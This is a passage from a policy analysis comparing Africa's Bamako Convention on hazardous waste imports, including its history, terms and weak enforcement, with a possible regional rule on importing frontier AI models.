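- *Whether importers can agree on a stricter rule.* Supporters have the Bamako Convention as proof that African states once did. Sceptics point to the slow progress of the Malabo Convention and to ASEAN's preference for voluntary guidelines. Much depends on whether governments see frontier AI mainly as a danger to keep out or as a tool they need.
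- *Whether they would enforce it.* The record on data protection is poor in many countries. Supporters hope that a shared institute would do what separate regulators can't, but it would need steady funding from governments that often don't fund their own AI strategies.
- *Whether the rule would spread.* Supporters expect diplomacy and imitation to carry it abroad. Sidney expects little influence without purchasing power and enforcement behind the rule. Both could be partly right, because other governments might copy a text that companies ignore.
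- *Whether the African Union is building such a rule for AI.* Yilma and Wodajo say its Continental AI Strategy was mainly meant to support Africa's position in UN talks in 2024. They quote the head of the African Union Commission at the time, who told ministers that the strategy would serve as an "advocacy" instrument. They found no clear path in it to a treaty. Okolo and Raji are more hopeful that it could lead to something binding.
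- *Whether a state can stop AI at a border.* Customs officers can turn back a ship carrying waste, whereas network blocks are easy to get around and open-weight models are easy to copy. But governments can still set conditions on what hospitals, banks and ministries use, even if they can't control every phone.
- *Who needs whom more.* African users and businesses currently need frontier models more than the developers need their custom. Sidney thinks this could change, because about 60% of Africans are under 25, and several countries have the energy, water and land that data centres require. Competition between American and Chinese suppliers could also help a bloc bargain. It could just as easily weaken a strict rule, if a supplier from one country were willing to sell what a supplier from the other had refused to change.

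## How African states agreed on a stricter waste ban than the global treaty

African states have agreed once before on a stricter rule than the global one. Between 1988 and 1991 they asked for a worldwide ban on the hazardous waste trade, failed to get it, and wrote their own treaty. The exporting countries were not part of that treaty, which made a strict ban easier to write but meant that it placed no duties on them.

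### Koko and the waste trade

Hazardous waste went to Africa mainly because disposal there was cheap. Stricter environmental laws had raised the cost of disposal in rich countries, and residents there increasingly refused to live near dumps. Webster-Main (2002) reports in *Keeping Africa Out of the Global Backyard* that disposing of a ton of waste could cost as much as $2,500 in the United States and as little as $3 in a poorer country.

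Some African governments agreed to accept waste for money. Guinea-Bissau signed a contract to take 12 million tons of toxic waste but cancelled it early in 1988, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nigeria Gets Tough on Toxic Dumping*. Some waste also arrived illegally. In Guinea, the authorities arrested at least 13 people in 1988 over 15,000 tons of incinerator ash from Philadelphia.

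In May 1988, the Council of Ministers of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), which the African Union later replaced, responded with *Dumping of Nuclear and Industrial Wastes in Africa* (1988). The ministers called dumping "a crime against Africa and the African people" and demanded that the companies clean up. They also told member states that had signed dumping deals to end them. The OAU therefore had to stop foreign companies from sending waste and some of its own members from accepting it.

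The best-known case, which came to light at about the same time, was in Koko, a small port in the Niger Delta. In 1987 and 1988 an Italian businessman, Gianfranco Raffaeli, shipped about 3,500 tonnes of toxic waste there. According to Down To Earth's *Strange ailments have besieged a town of Nigeria*, port officials were told that it was building material, and a resident stored it behind his house for $50 a month. The drums contained asbestos fibres and PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. They leaked into the soil and groundwater, and several villagers became seriously ill, as Claudio De Majo recounts in *Italy's Poison Ships* (2020), on the Environment & Society Portal.

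Webster-Main describes the OAU resolution as a response to Koko, but misdates the resolution to 1989. The ministers finished their meeting on 23 May 1988. De Majo says Nigeria found the waste that month, while Ogbodo (2009), in *Two Decades After the Koko Incident*, says June, so the ministers may not have known about it. Olsen and Princen, in *Hazardous Waste Trade, North and South*, also found that many African countries had already begun to call for a ban. Koko probably added urgency and publicity to an existing campaign.

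Nigeria detained an Italian ship and withdrew its ambassador, and Italy agreed to take the waste back. One cargo ship carrying it, the *Karin B*, docked at Livorno in September 1988. Residents of Manfredonia kept out another, the *Deep Sea Carrier*, with a strike that lasted more than a month, and no Italian port accepted it until April 1989. Nigeria had no treaty to rely on, but it could send back the cargo and detain an Italian ship. A smaller country might have had less influence over Italy.

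### The failed ban in Basel

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had begun work on a global waste treaty in 1987. In an account for the United Nations, Katharina Kummer Peiry, who later headed the treaty's secretariat, writes that OAU members led a large group of developing countries that wanted to ban all movement of hazardous waste across borders, and that environmental groups supported them (Kummer Peiry, in *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*).

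Many industrial countries wanted a controlled trade instead. Most shipments went from one industrial country to another, and some of the waste contained materials worth recycling. UNEP also opposed a complete ban because it would stop countries from sending waste to foreign plants that could dispose of it more safely. According to Webster-Main, the Netherlands was in roughly this position because local conditions ruled out safe disposal. UNEP's argument is a good one against a worldwide ban, but a much weaker one against a ban on shipments to countries without safe plants.

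African and Western governments met in Dakar in January 1989 to discuss their differences but ended in open disagreement. A month later the OAU's ministers complained that the draft treaty would regulate the waste trade instead of prohibiting it. In their *Resolution on Global Convention for the Control of Trans-boundary Movement* (1989), they asked African countries to agree on a common position and hold to it until the treaty was finished.

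Delegates from 116 states adopted the Basel Convention unanimously on 22 March 1989, but the African states refused to sign it that day. They considered the treaty too weak, according to a statement made on behalf of Mali's president, who then chaired the OAU. Kummer Peiry says their refusal considerably surprised the other delegations. The United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany also put off signing, because they thought the treaty might be too strict.

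The African delegations signed only the conference's Final Act, a formal record of its work, according to *Ending the Traffic in Toxic Waste*. In July the OAU's ministers noted that member states had still not signed the treaty, in line with a decision of the African Group. Webster-Main says that Nigeria was the only OAU member to ratify early. Refusing to sign was a fairly easy way to show solidarity, because each government kept its right to refuse waste either way.

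The African states did get two concessions on the ban. At Greenpeace's suggestion, negotiators added a clause that requires the treaty's members to reconsider a complete or partial ban at regular intervals, and members adopted a partial ban in 1995. Negotiators also left individual states free to ban imports.

### The opening that Basel left

The *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989) relies on prior informed consent. The exporting state must notify the importing state of a planned shipment or require the exporter to do so. The waste can't leave until the importing state has agreed in writing and confirmed that a contract provides for environmentally sound disposal. African leaders feared that a government short of money would agree too easily, and that the procedure would make a harmful trade look respectable.

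Article 11 of the Basel Convention allows parties to make regional agreements on waste if the terms are "not less environmentally sound" than Basel's own. UNEP describes the Bamako Convention as a response to this article. The preamble adopted by the Organization of African Unity also cites Article 11, and describes it as permitting regional agreements "equal to or stronger than" Basel.

African states probably didn't need Article 11 to ban imports, because Basel's preamble recognises every state's right to refuse foreign hazardous waste and Article 4 lets parties impose additional requirements. Article 11's most direct effect is to let Basel's parties trade waste with countries outside the treaty, which Basel otherwise forbids. For the African ban, it mattered more politically, because it allowed the OAU to present a stricter regional treaty as part of the global system.

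Article 4 of the Basel Convention also requires parties not to permit hazardous waste exports to any party that has notified them of an import ban. An African state that joined Basel and notified its ban could therefore rely on the legal duty of exporting parties as well as its own customs officers. A regional AI rule would have no such support today, because no global treaty obliges the United States or China to stop a company from supplying a model to a country that has banned it.

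### From a resolution to a treaty

OAU ministers set up a group of legal and environmental experts to draft an African convention in their *Resolution on Global Convention for the Control of Transboundary Movement* (1989). The OAU's *Resolution on the Implementation of CM/Res.1225 (L)* (1990) thanked UNEP, the UN Economic Commission for Africa, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee and Greenpeace International for their cooperation. It also asked member states to comment on the draft before the final meeting.

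That meeting took place in Bamako, the capital of Mali, from 23 to 30 January 1991. UNEP says that twelve states negotiated the treaty, and the signature page shows that twelve signed it on the last day. But the OAU had already been drafting it for more than a year on behalf of all its members. UNEP's page also lists the *Probo Koala* dumping in Ivory Coast among the causes of the treaty, which cannot be right because the dumping happened in 2006.

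The OAU's *Resolution on the Bamako Convention* (1991) described the treaty as an answer to "the loopholes contained in the Basel Convention" and urged members to ratify it. The treaty needed ten ratifications to enter into force, half as many as Basel. Basel got its twenty in about three years, but Bamako took until 22 April 1998.

Agreement was easier than it would be for AI, partly because African governments had recent cases of harm that nobody could dispute and each had a reason to want its neighbours bound. A company that one country turned away could try the next, and a government under financial pressure might accept the waste. Webster-Main adds that OAU members doubted they could enforce national bans alone. The Bamako Convention allowed no reservations, which made it harder for any one member to accept waste for money.

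### What counts as hazardous waste

The two treaties differ first in their definitions. Under Basel, a waste in one of the listed categories is hazardous unless it has none of the listed dangerous characteristics, such as being poisonous, corrosive or explosive. Under Bamako's Article 2, a substance needs to meet only one of four tests:

- It belongs to a listed category of waste. The list includes household waste and the ash from burning it, which Basel puts in a separate group of "other wastes".
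- It has a listed dangerous characteristic.
- The law of the exporting, importing or transit state defines it as hazardous waste. Basel has a similar test.
- It is a hazardous substance that the country of manufacture has banned or refused to register for health and environmental reasons, or that has lost its registration there, including by voluntary withdrawal.

Article 2 also covers radioactive waste, which Basel leaves to other treaties when they already control it.

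The fourth test goes furthest beyond Basel because it covers products. Kuepouo's *Why Africa's Own Treaty May Be the Key* describes it as applying to chemicals that any government has banned or severely restricted. The treaty text is narrower, since only action in the country of manufacture counts and a severe restriction short of a ban isn't enough.

The first test matters for substances that nobody understands well. Both treaties list waste chemicals from research or teaching whose effects on people or the environment are unknown. Basel exempts such a chemical if it has none of the dangerous characteristics. Under Bamako, being on the list is enough, so an importing state can refuse the chemical without testing it. A cautious importer might want a similar rule for a new AI model that it can't evaluate.

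### What the articles require, and of whom

Only members of the OAU, now the African Union, can join the Bamako Convention, so its duties fall only on African governments, even where the wording seems broader.

Article 4.1 of the Bamako Convention requires each party to prohibit the import of all hazardous waste "for any reason" from states outside the treaty, including African ones. The ban covers waste meant for recycling, whereas Basel permits shipments that the importing country needs as raw material. Webster-Main points out that India and the Philippines rely on imported car batteries as a source of lead. Bamako's parties gave up that kind of trade. The argument for the ban is that recycling often served as a pretext for dumping, and that even genuine recycling leaves toxic residues.

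Parties can still trade waste with each other if the importing state consents in writing. They need a separate notification for every shipment, whereas Basel allows one notification to cover a year of similar shipments. The treaty also does not stop an African state from sending waste to a safer plant outside the continent. This largely answers UNEP's objection to a complete ban.

Articles 4.1 and 9 of the treaty class illegal imports as a crime, but the treaty can't be used to prosecute anyone directly. Each party must pass its own law, with penalties high enough to punish and deter everyone who plans, carries out or assists the import. Prosecutors could enforce such a law more easily against a port official in Lagos than against a manager in Milan.

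Webster-Main credits Article 9 of the Bamako Convention with several harsh national laws, including one in Ivory Coast with prison terms of up to twenty years. But the source cited for these laws dates from 1994, four years before the convention entered into force. The OAU had been asking members to pass such laws since 1989, so its political campaign probably did more than Article 9 to bring them about.

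Article 4.3 requires parties to "strive to adopt" a precautionary approach to pollution, which includes preventing the release of possibly harmful substances without waiting for scientific proof. Webster-Main reads this as extending the treaty to wastes that may be hazardous but haven't been proved so. The wording gives that reading weak support. The clause mainly concerns pollution and cleaner production within Africa, and it would be hard to accuse a government of a breach if it made an honest effort and failed. The scope of the import ban comes from the definitions in Article 2, which are firm rules.

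Article 5 requires each party to appoint a national body to act as a "Dumpwatch". The ministers had complained in February 1989 that Basel's draft did not provide adequately for one. But the article only requires the body to coordinate with the government departments and private groups concerned, and gives it no inspectors, budget or power to search a ship.

**Return of illegal waste (Article 9).** If the exporter or producer of the waste is at fault, the exporting state must ensure that the waste goes back within 30 days of learning about the illegal shipment. If the importer is at fault, the importing state must ensure its return.

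The exporting state's duty is the weakest part of the Bamako treaty. Bamako defines a "state of export" as any state from which waste departs, while Basel limits the term to its own parties. Bamako's wording therefore covers Italy or the United States, but a treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't accepted it. The duty has legal force only when waste moves between African parties, whereas the OAU was worried about waste from outside Africa.

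Basel partly fills this gap. It also requires the exporting state to take back illegal shipments within 30 days, and it binds European exporters that have joined. Its rule is slightly looser, because the state may dispose of the waste in another approved way if return is impracticable. It also doesn't help against exporters in countries that haven't ratified Basel, which still included the United States when Webster-Main wrote in 2002.

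Article 4.3 of the Bamako Convention requires parties to impose unlimited liability on those who generate hazardous waste and to hold each of them liable for all of the damage. Webster-Main takes this to include distant foreign producers. But the duty appears under the heading "Waste Generation in Africa", so it may cover only waste produced on the continent. Article 12 leaves compensation for damage from cross-border shipments to a later protocol, to be drafted by a group of experts. That protocol still did not exist eleven years after the Bamako conference, when Webster-Main wrote. Parties to the Basel Convention adopted a liability protocol in 1999, but it had not entered into force by 2010.

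Parties also accepted stronger supervision. The secretariat must check any claim that a party has broken the rules and report to all parties. If negotiation doesn't settle a dispute, the parties must take it to a special panel or the International Court of Justice, whereas under Basel that step needs their agreement. These rules are unusually strict for a regional treaty, but only African governments can be held accountable under them.

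### A drum of banned pesticide

Suppose a European company makes a pesticide that its government then bans because it causes cancer and pollutes groundwater. The company has one unused drum left and finds a buyer in a West African country that belongs to both the global treaty and the African one.

Basel covers the drum only if it is waste, meaning that someone is disposing of it, intends to, or must under national law. If the buyer wants to spray the pesticide on crops, the drum is still a product. The company can ship it without Basel's consent procedure, although separate rules on trade in chemicals may apply.

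Different rules apply if the company sends the drum to be buried or burned. Basel's list includes waste from making and using pesticides, and this pesticide is also toxic, so the drum is hazardous waste. The European government must make sure that the West African government has been notified and has agreed in writing. Under the treaty as it stood in 1989, a West African minister who accepted a fee and confirmed a disposal contract could let the drum in, provided that the disposal was environmentally sound. If the country had given notice that it banned such imports, the European government would have to stop the shipment.

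Under the Bamako Convention, the drum counts as hazardous waste because the country that made the pesticide has banned it, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. The West African government must prohibit the import and treat it as a crime, and no minister can consent to an exception.

The clause on banned products can be read to cover usable pesticides, though the buyer's lawyer might object that Article 1 defines hazardous wastes as "wastes". The clause refers to "substances", while the other three refer to "wastes", and it would add very little if it applied only to things that people were already throwing away. Kuepouo also reads it as covering chemicals that aren't waste in the ordinary sense.

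However, the importing country would have to find the drum on its own. Bamako doesn't bind the European government, and Basel doesn't apply to a product, so nobody in Europe has a duty under either treaty to stop the sale or take the drum back. The West African government could try to fix this with a law ordering the destruction of all such pesticides, which would arguably make the drum waste under Basel. The European government might reply that a foreign law can't turn a product into waste before it has left the factory.

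The result also depends on where the company makes the pesticide. If it moved production to a country that still allowed the chemical, Bamako's clause on banned products would no longer apply, even if every government in Europe had banned it. A similar clause for AI would have fewer official decisions to rely on. Pesticides usually need a registration, which a regulator can refuse or cancel, but American federal law does not yet require one for frontier models.

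## How far the Bamako ban has been enforced

The Bamako ban depends on officials in the importing country to find and refuse forbidden shipments. About half of Africa's states have accepted that duty, but most have since given the treaty little money or attention. In the best-documented cases, parties found the waste only after it had landed.

### Which countries have joined

UNEP's *Report of the Conference of the Parties to the Bamako Convention* (2020) counts 29 parties among Africa's 54 UN member states. Kuepouo gives the same figure in an article written after July 2025, so probably no country had joined in more than five years. The African Union's online table, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, can't confirm this because the organisation last updated its Bamako entry in December 2017.

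Some of the countries most exposed to the waste trade are not parties to the convention. Nigeria, where the Koko dumping took place, did not sign until December 2008 and has not ratified. Ghana and Kenya have also signed without ratifying. South Africa, Algeria and Morocco had not signed by January 2019, according to the African Court's *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the Bamako Convention* (2019). Guinea, which arrested people over Philadelphia's incinerator ash in 1988, signed on the day of adoption but is not among the 29 parties UNEP lists. Ten of the twelve states that signed that day eventually ratified, though Egypt took 13 years and Burkina Faso 18.

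Kenya's case suggests that a treaty can stall without anyone opposing it. The cabinet agreed to begin accession in May 2022. That December a parliamentary committee advertised for comments in two national newspapers and received none, according to the *Report on the Ratification of the Bamako Convention* (2023) by Kenya's National Assembly. In June 2026 AfricanLII, an online library of African law, still listed only Kenya's signature from 2003. Somalia may join sooner, as it was in the final stages of ratifying in January 2026, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *African youth governments and experts strengthen fight against hazardous waste* (2026).

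An AI treaty that also lacked Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa would have little commercial weight, because they are among the continent's largest technology markets. Developers would have even less reason to change their products.

### Three conferences in 28 years

The first conference of the parties was due by April 1999, within a year of the treaty's entry into force, but the parties did not meet until June 2013. They met again in Abidjan in January 2018 and in Brazzaville in February 2020. Their rules provide for a meeting about every two years, so they expected a fourth in 2022, but no government had offered to host it by the end of the Brazzaville meeting. African environment ministers were still calling for a meeting in July 2025, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Ordinary Session of the African Ministerial Conference on the Environment* (2025) records. In August 2026 InforMEA,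 a UN database of environmental treaties, listed only the first three.

The main reason seems to be a lack of money. Dawda Badgie, who runs Gambia's environment agency, spoke for the African region at a 2025 Geneva meeting on the Basel Convention and its sister treaties. He said inadequate funding had limited the Bamako Convention to three conferences, and asked the other treaties for financial and technical support (Sanyang, 2025, *Gambia introduces CRP on Bamako Convention to BRS-COP 2025*). The COVID-19 pandemic may have caused some of the delay after 2020, but not all of it, because Africa's environment ministers met online in 2021 and in person in 2023.

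The Brazzaville conference set each party's dues at just $7,284.50 a year. Only four parties had paid their dues for 2018 and 2019, and the conference acknowledged that there had been no money for the work approved at the previous meeting. Poverty doesn't fully explain the missed payments, because the delegates thanked Ethiopia and Mozambique, among others, for contributing to the regular budget. Most governments probably gave the treaty a low priority.

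The parties then took on commitments much larger than the dues they weren't paying. They approved an emergency fund of $2.5 million, after their second conference had cut it to $100,000, and asked each party for a one-off payment of $86,207. They also agreed to move the secretariat from UNEP's offices in Nairobi to Bamako. UNEP put the cost of keeping it in Nairobi at $297,000 a year, which would pay for a quarter of one officer's time, a full-time assistant and some support. The version of the move the parties chose would cost $650,000 a year, or about $22,400 per party. A regional institute able to test frontier AI models would cost far more than either arrangement.

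The parties have collected little information about how they apply the ban. At their conference in Brazzaville, only 13 of the 29 parties submitted valid credentials. Delegates didn't reach the agenda item on national reporting, and ministers ran out of time for a round table on keeping out hazardous imports. In one decision, the conference noted "low levels of implementation" more than 20 years after the treaty entered into force.

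The same decision let parties reuse the reports they already send to the Basel Convention and two related chemicals treaties. This saves work for small ministries. But those reports follow other treaties' definitions, so they may leave out waste that only Bamako treats as hazardous.

The clause on banned products has had a similar history. Customs officers can't apply it without knowing which substances it covers, so the first conference asked for a list. By 2020 the secretariat had a list of 575 substances, but the parties only encouraged each other to use it and left formal adoption to a special meeting or the fourth conference. InforMEA lists neither meeting. A regional ban on AI models withdrawn abroad would need a similar list, updated much more often because developers replace models every few months.

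In January 2026 the secretariat presented an online clearing-house where parties can file reports and notify each other of shipments, leaving a digital record of each one. This should help governments supervise legal trade between African states, but it will do less to stop smuggling because smugglers don't file notices.

### The Probo Koala

The best-known dumping since Koko happened in a country that had joined the treaty. Côte d'Ivoire ratified it in 1994, and the ban had been in force for eight years when the *Probo Koala* arrived in Abidjan with toxic liquid waste in August 2006.

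Trafigura, the commodities trader involved, had declined to have the waste treated in the Netherlands for about $620,000, according to Amnesty International. It hired an Ivorian company, Tommy, which offered to handle the waste for $17,000. More than 500 tonnes ended up at 18 sites around the city. The fumes killed 17 people by the official toll and left tens of thousands with symptoms of poisoning, according to allAfrica's *Twenty Years After Probo Koala, Africa Still Grapples With 'Waste Colonialism'* (2026).

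The treaty required Côte d'Ivoire to keep hazardous waste out and punish those who brought it in. The country failed to keep the waste out and only partly succeeded in punishing those responsible. In 2008 an Ivorian court sentenced the head of Tommy to 20 years in prison and a shipping agent to five. Trafigura, which denied responsibility for the dumping, had agreed in 2007 to pay €152 million to clean up the sites and compensate victims, and in return the Ivorian authorities dropped their proceedings against the company. A Dutch court later fined Trafigura €1 million for illegally exporting the waste.

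The long prison sentences went to people in Côte d'Ivoire, while the foreign company paid money. This outcome was likely because the treaty relies on national criminal law. A regional AI law would have the same problem with a developer that has no office or staff in the region.

Denis Yao Pipira, who represents victims' associations, says the settlement gave Trafigura immunity and stopped victims from suing it in Ivorian courts. Human rights groups instead took the state to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. In 2023 the court held that Côte d'Ivoire had violated rights including the right to life, found its compensation arrangements insufficient and ordered it to create a fund for the victims. The fund did not exist three years later. *Déchets toxiques : l'ONU alerte* (Bailly, 2026) reports that victims' organisations were still asking for redress in September 2026. The Ivorian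 authorities maintain that all the polluted sites have been clean since 2015.

The Bamako Convention gave the victims no quicker route to compensation. Its promised liability protocol was not in place in 2006, and the secretariat was still reporting to the 2020 conference on nominations to the liability expert group. The 2023 ruling was important, but it came 17 years after the dumping and held an African government responsible rather than the company.

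In 2014, African leaders tried to fill the gap in criminal law by adopting a protocol for a regional court that could try companies as well as individuals for trafficking in hazardous waste. In *Prosecuting Dirty Dumping in Africa*, Sirleaf writes that no existing international criminal tribunal can try companies or try anyone for this crime, and argues that the court could help countries whose own judges can't handle such cases. But the African Union's treaty table, updated for this protocol in June 2026, gives no date for the protocol's entry into force.

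### Waste that went back

Tunisia, a party since 1992, had more success getting waste returned. In 2020 an Italian company sent 282 containers to the port of Sousse. The papers described plastic for recycling, but the containers held mixed household waste. Household waste is on Bamako's list, so the import was illegal even if officials had approved it. That December the government dismissed its environment minister over the affair, and the police arrested him. Italy took back more than 200 of the containers in February 2022.

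Basel, which binds both Tunisia and Italy, was the only basis for a legal claim that Italy take the waste back. Even so, Tunisia waited more than a year after the scandal broke for the waste to be returned. In 1988, with no treaty in force, Nigeria detained an Italian ship and got the first shipload of the Koko waste back to Italy within a few months. The speed of return seems to depend at least as much on what the importing state can threaten as on what the treaties require.

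In a smaller case, Liberia's environment agency ordered the return in January 2020 of four containers of chemical waste that smugglers had brought in from Greece. In *Bamako Convention on Hazardous Wastes 22 years on*, Ngounou presents this as an example to follow, but says the convention is not really applied in most of Africa.

Both countries acted after the waste had landed, which was possible because the containers were still there to send back. A state that discovers a fault in an open-weight AI model has nothing comparable to return.

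### Used electronics

Much of the waste that reaches Africa arrives among useful goods. Traders import old computers, televisions and refrigerators, sell the ones that work and discard the rest. People often burn or dismantle the discarded machines to recover copper and other metals, and this can release lead, mercury and other poisons.

The best measurements come from Lagos. *Person in the Port Project* (Odeyingbo, Nnorom and Deubzer, 2017) assessed used electronics imported through the city's ports in 2015 and 2016. It estimated that 60,000 to 71,000 tonnes arrived each year, about three quarters of it from the European Union. At least 19% of the devices didn't work in basic tests. If the share was similar by weight, more than 11,000 tonnes a year were waste on arrival.

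These figures don't measure how well countries enforce the Bamako ban, because Nigeria isn't a party. They are better evidence about Basel, which binds both Nigeria and the EU's members. They also suggest that the Bamako ban would be hard to apply if Nigeria joined, because an inspector can't tell from a container's papers whether a television works, and often can't tell by looking at it.

The parties' conference in Brazzaville called on African states to treat used electronics as hazardous waste if they are broken or untested. This would shift the burden of proof from the inspector to the exporter, who would have to show that the goods work. A regional AI rule could likewise keep a model out of hospitals until its supplier had produced test results in the languages the patients speak. But the conference could only urge governments to pass such laws for electronics.

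Even working equipment can soon become waste if it is old when it arrives, and few African countries can recycle it safely. Africa generated about 3.5 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, and formal recyclers collected and processed less than 1% of it, according to International Telecommunication Union figures that Bailly cites. This total includes devices that people in Africa bought new and wore out, so it is a poor measure of illegal imports.

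Governments also have reasons to tolerate the trade in used goods. Greenpeace estimated that 30% to 40% of the second-hand clothing imported into Kenya in 2019 was worthless, but second-hand markets provide jobs and affordable clothes. A strict rule on used goods would therefore hurt Africans more than the ban on toxic waste did, which makes it a closer comparison for rules on AI models.

### Whether waste treaties reduce shipments

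None of these cases shows how much waste would have come without a ban. The economists Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson studied a similar question about the Basel Convention in *Waste of Effort?* (2014). Countries joined Basel at different times, so the economists could compare the yearly waste trade between two countries before and after one of them ratified. This method avoids mistaking lasting differences between countries, such as distance, for effects of the treaty. They found almost no evidence that ratifying the convention, or its later ban on exports from richer to poorer countries, had reduced shipments.

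Only part of this carries over to Bamako. Basel's parties could consent to shipments and trade as much as before without breaking any rule. Basel's export ban is closer to the Bamako ban, but it was not yet in force internationally when Kellenberg and Levinson studied it. Trade records also miss smuggling. Sirleaf points out that the usual estimates of hazardous waste moving from rich to poor countries cover only legal transfers, because illegal ones are much harder to count.

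Still, the study gives little reason to expect ratification alone to change a trade. Basel had most of the exporting countries as members and a functioning secretariat, yet it had almost no effect on recorded shipments. Bamako has no exporting countries from outside Africa as members and barely has a secretariat.

Defenders of the ban can reasonably answer that a few illegal cargoes don't prove it useless. Sirleaf recounts that in the 1980s Benin's government signed a ten-year disposal contract that described the material as "complex organic matter", and the money offered to African countries sometimes exceeded their annual output. Disposal was still far cheaper in Africa in 2006, so the 500 tonnes dumped in Abidjan could be a small fraction of what would have come if ministers had been free to sell permission.

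The later cases differ from the contracts of the 1980s. The waste in Tunisia and Liberia was smuggled in or entered under false papers, and the Abidjan deal was with a private contractor. One exception is an $80 million contract to dump waste in Somalia, which Swiss and Italian companies reportedly negotiated in 1992 with a man described as the country's health minister, but Somalia was in a civil war and had not ratified the treaty. The strongest claim for the African campaign is that it made open government deals unacceptable. It is uncertain how much of that is due to Bamako, because the OAU's campaign, Basel and several harsh national laws all came before the treaty took effect.

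China has shown that an import ban can change a trade when a strong state enforces it. It received almost half of the world's waste until 2018, when it banned imports of many kinds of solid waste. Western exporters then looked for other destinations, particularly in Asia and Africa. The ban worked for China partly by diverting waste to countries with weaker controls, and the same could happen within Africa if some states enforce Bamako while their neighbours stay outside it.

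Comparing parties with non-parties doesn't settle the matter either. allAfrica names Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya, all outside the treaty, as regular destinations for large quantities of imported waste. The ban may be protecting its members, but it may equally be that countries with busy ports and a large trade in used goods attract more waste and are less willing to ban it. Kellenberg and Levinson's method would give a better answer if applied to countries that joined late, such as Egypt in 2004 and Rwanda in 2018, comparing each country's imports before and after it joined. The figures would still cover only the waste that exporters had declared.

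## Whether the regional ban changed the global rule

Poor enforcement of the Bamako ban in Africa would matter less if the ban had helped persuade other countries to stop sending waste. In 1994 the parties to the global Basel Convention decided to ban hazardous waste exports from rich countries to poorer ones. They adopted the ban as a treaty amendment in 1995, and it took effect on 5 December 2019. The negotiating record suggests that the African governments' campaign did much to bring about the global ban, but that the Bamako treaty itself did fairly little.

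### Europe's promise before Bamako

In December 1989, thirteen months before the Bamako conference, the European Community agreed to stop exporting hazardous and radioactive waste to a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states. This commitment was part of the fourth Lomé Convention, an aid and trade agreement. In return, the ACP states had to ban waste imports from all countries, according to the British government's summary in Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament. Lomé IV took effect on 1 September 1991, according to ECOLEX's *Fourth ACP-EEC Convention* (1989).

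Nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa belonged to the ACP group, so most of the governments that adopted the Bamako Convention had already promised Europe an import ban in Lomé IV. Bamako added North Africa and the clause on banned products. Unlike Bamako, Lomé IV also bound the exporting countries, because they had signed it. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 259/93* (1993), the European law on waste shipments, cites Lomé IV's waste clause.

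An equivalent for AI would be a trade agreement in which the United States or China promised to stop its companies from supplying a model to a region that had refused it.

### Bans in other regions

Other regions adopted bans of their own. They differ most in whether they bind any exporting countries.

| Agreement | Adopted | Duty on importers | Duty on exporters from outside the importing group |
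|---|---|---|---|
| Lomé IV | December 1989 | ACP states ban imports from everywhere | European Community states stop exports to ACP states |
| Bamako Convention | January 1991 | African parties ban imports from outside the treaty | None |
| Central American agreement | December 1992 | Six states ban imports into the region | None |
| Waigani Convention | September 1995 | Pacific island states ban imports from outside the treaty area | Australia and New Zealand stop exports to the island states |
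| Izmir Protocol (Mediterranean) | October 1996 | Members outside the EU ban imports | Members stop exports to countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich states |

The Central American agreement is the clearest case of copying. Puckett (1997), in *The Basel Ban*, writes that Bamako inspired the six governments. Their agreement uses Bamako's definition of hazardous waste, according to *Country Status*, a table kept by the Basel Action Network, the campaign group Puckett was writing for. The agreement also bars toxic substances that the country of manufacture does not permit. Parliamentarians from ASEAN countries voted in 1993 for a similar treaty in Southeast Asia, but the vote had not produced one by 1997.

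The bans also pushed the trade into other regions. According to Puckett, waste traders turned to South America and the Caribbean when African states refused them, and then to Eastern Europe after the Berlin Wall fell. This gave governments outside Africa a reason to want a ban on the exporters.

### How the global ban passed

The Basel parties first met in Uruguay in December 1992. The Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, asked them to ban all hazardous waste exports from OECD countries to the rest of the world. The parties instead asked industrial countries to stop only exports for final disposal, according to SPREP's *Basel Convention*, a factsheet from the Pacific islands' environment programme. That left out waste sent for recycling, which was most of the trade. In Greenpeace's records, 89% of the waste deals with a known purpose in 1993 were labelled as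 recycling or some other further use, up from 36% between 1980 and 1988.

At the second meeting, in Geneva in March 1994, the G77 refused any exceptions and offered to negotiate only on the starting date. *A Victory for Environment and Justice* (Puckett and Fogel 1994), an account for Greenpeace, describes how the opposition gave way. The European Union proposed a list of developing countries willing to take certain wastes for recycling, which Bakary Kante of Senegal called "a mixture of nonsense". China and ten Eastern European states backed the G77, which could have won a vote if anyone had called one. Denmark had already broken with the EU's position in 1992. Italy offered a new text that was stronger than the others but let its partners save face, and EU environment ministers meeting in Brussels came round to it. Germany, the largest waste exporter, followed reluctantly, and then Britain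 did too.

Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, which was not a party, held out against the ban until the last day. They got a delay until the end of 1997 for waste sent for recycling. The parties adopted it by consensus.

The exporting countries were giving up little. A delegate from El Salvador reminded them of their own claim that only 1% of OECD hazardous waste went to non-OECD countries. Access to foreign users is worth far more to AI developers, so their governments would probably resist a similar rule much harder.

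Opponents then argued that the 1994 decision wasn't legally binding, so its supporters had to pass an amendment to the treaty in September 1995. Some developing countries had become less sure about the ban. Lipman (2002) describes a dilemma for those with large recycling industries that relied on imported waste. Puckett says that India, Brazil, the Philippines and South Korea argued against the ban, and that about 30 Indian industrialists came wearing badges that read "Recycle Now".

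The Basel Convention Secretariat's *Decisions and Report Adopted by the Third Meeting of the Conference* (1995) gives a calmer, official account. Many delegations strongly supported the amendment, some wanted it to cover only final disposal, and a few thought a ban on recycling shipments premature. The parties adopted it by consensus on 22 September, with Kante presiding, and the Philippines then expressed support. Canada and Australia said they would not ratify until the parties had defined hazardous waste more clearly, and Russia said it could not accept the amendment.

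The next dispute was over Annex VII, which lists the members of the OECD and the EU, plus Liechtenstein. The amendment stops these countries from sending hazardous waste to any country not on the list, so a country that joined the list could keep receiving waste from the others. Monaco, Israel and Slovenia asked to join in February 1998, according to the Basel Action Network's *Basel Ban Victory at COP4* (1998). Campaigners feared that more countries would follow until the ban had little effect.

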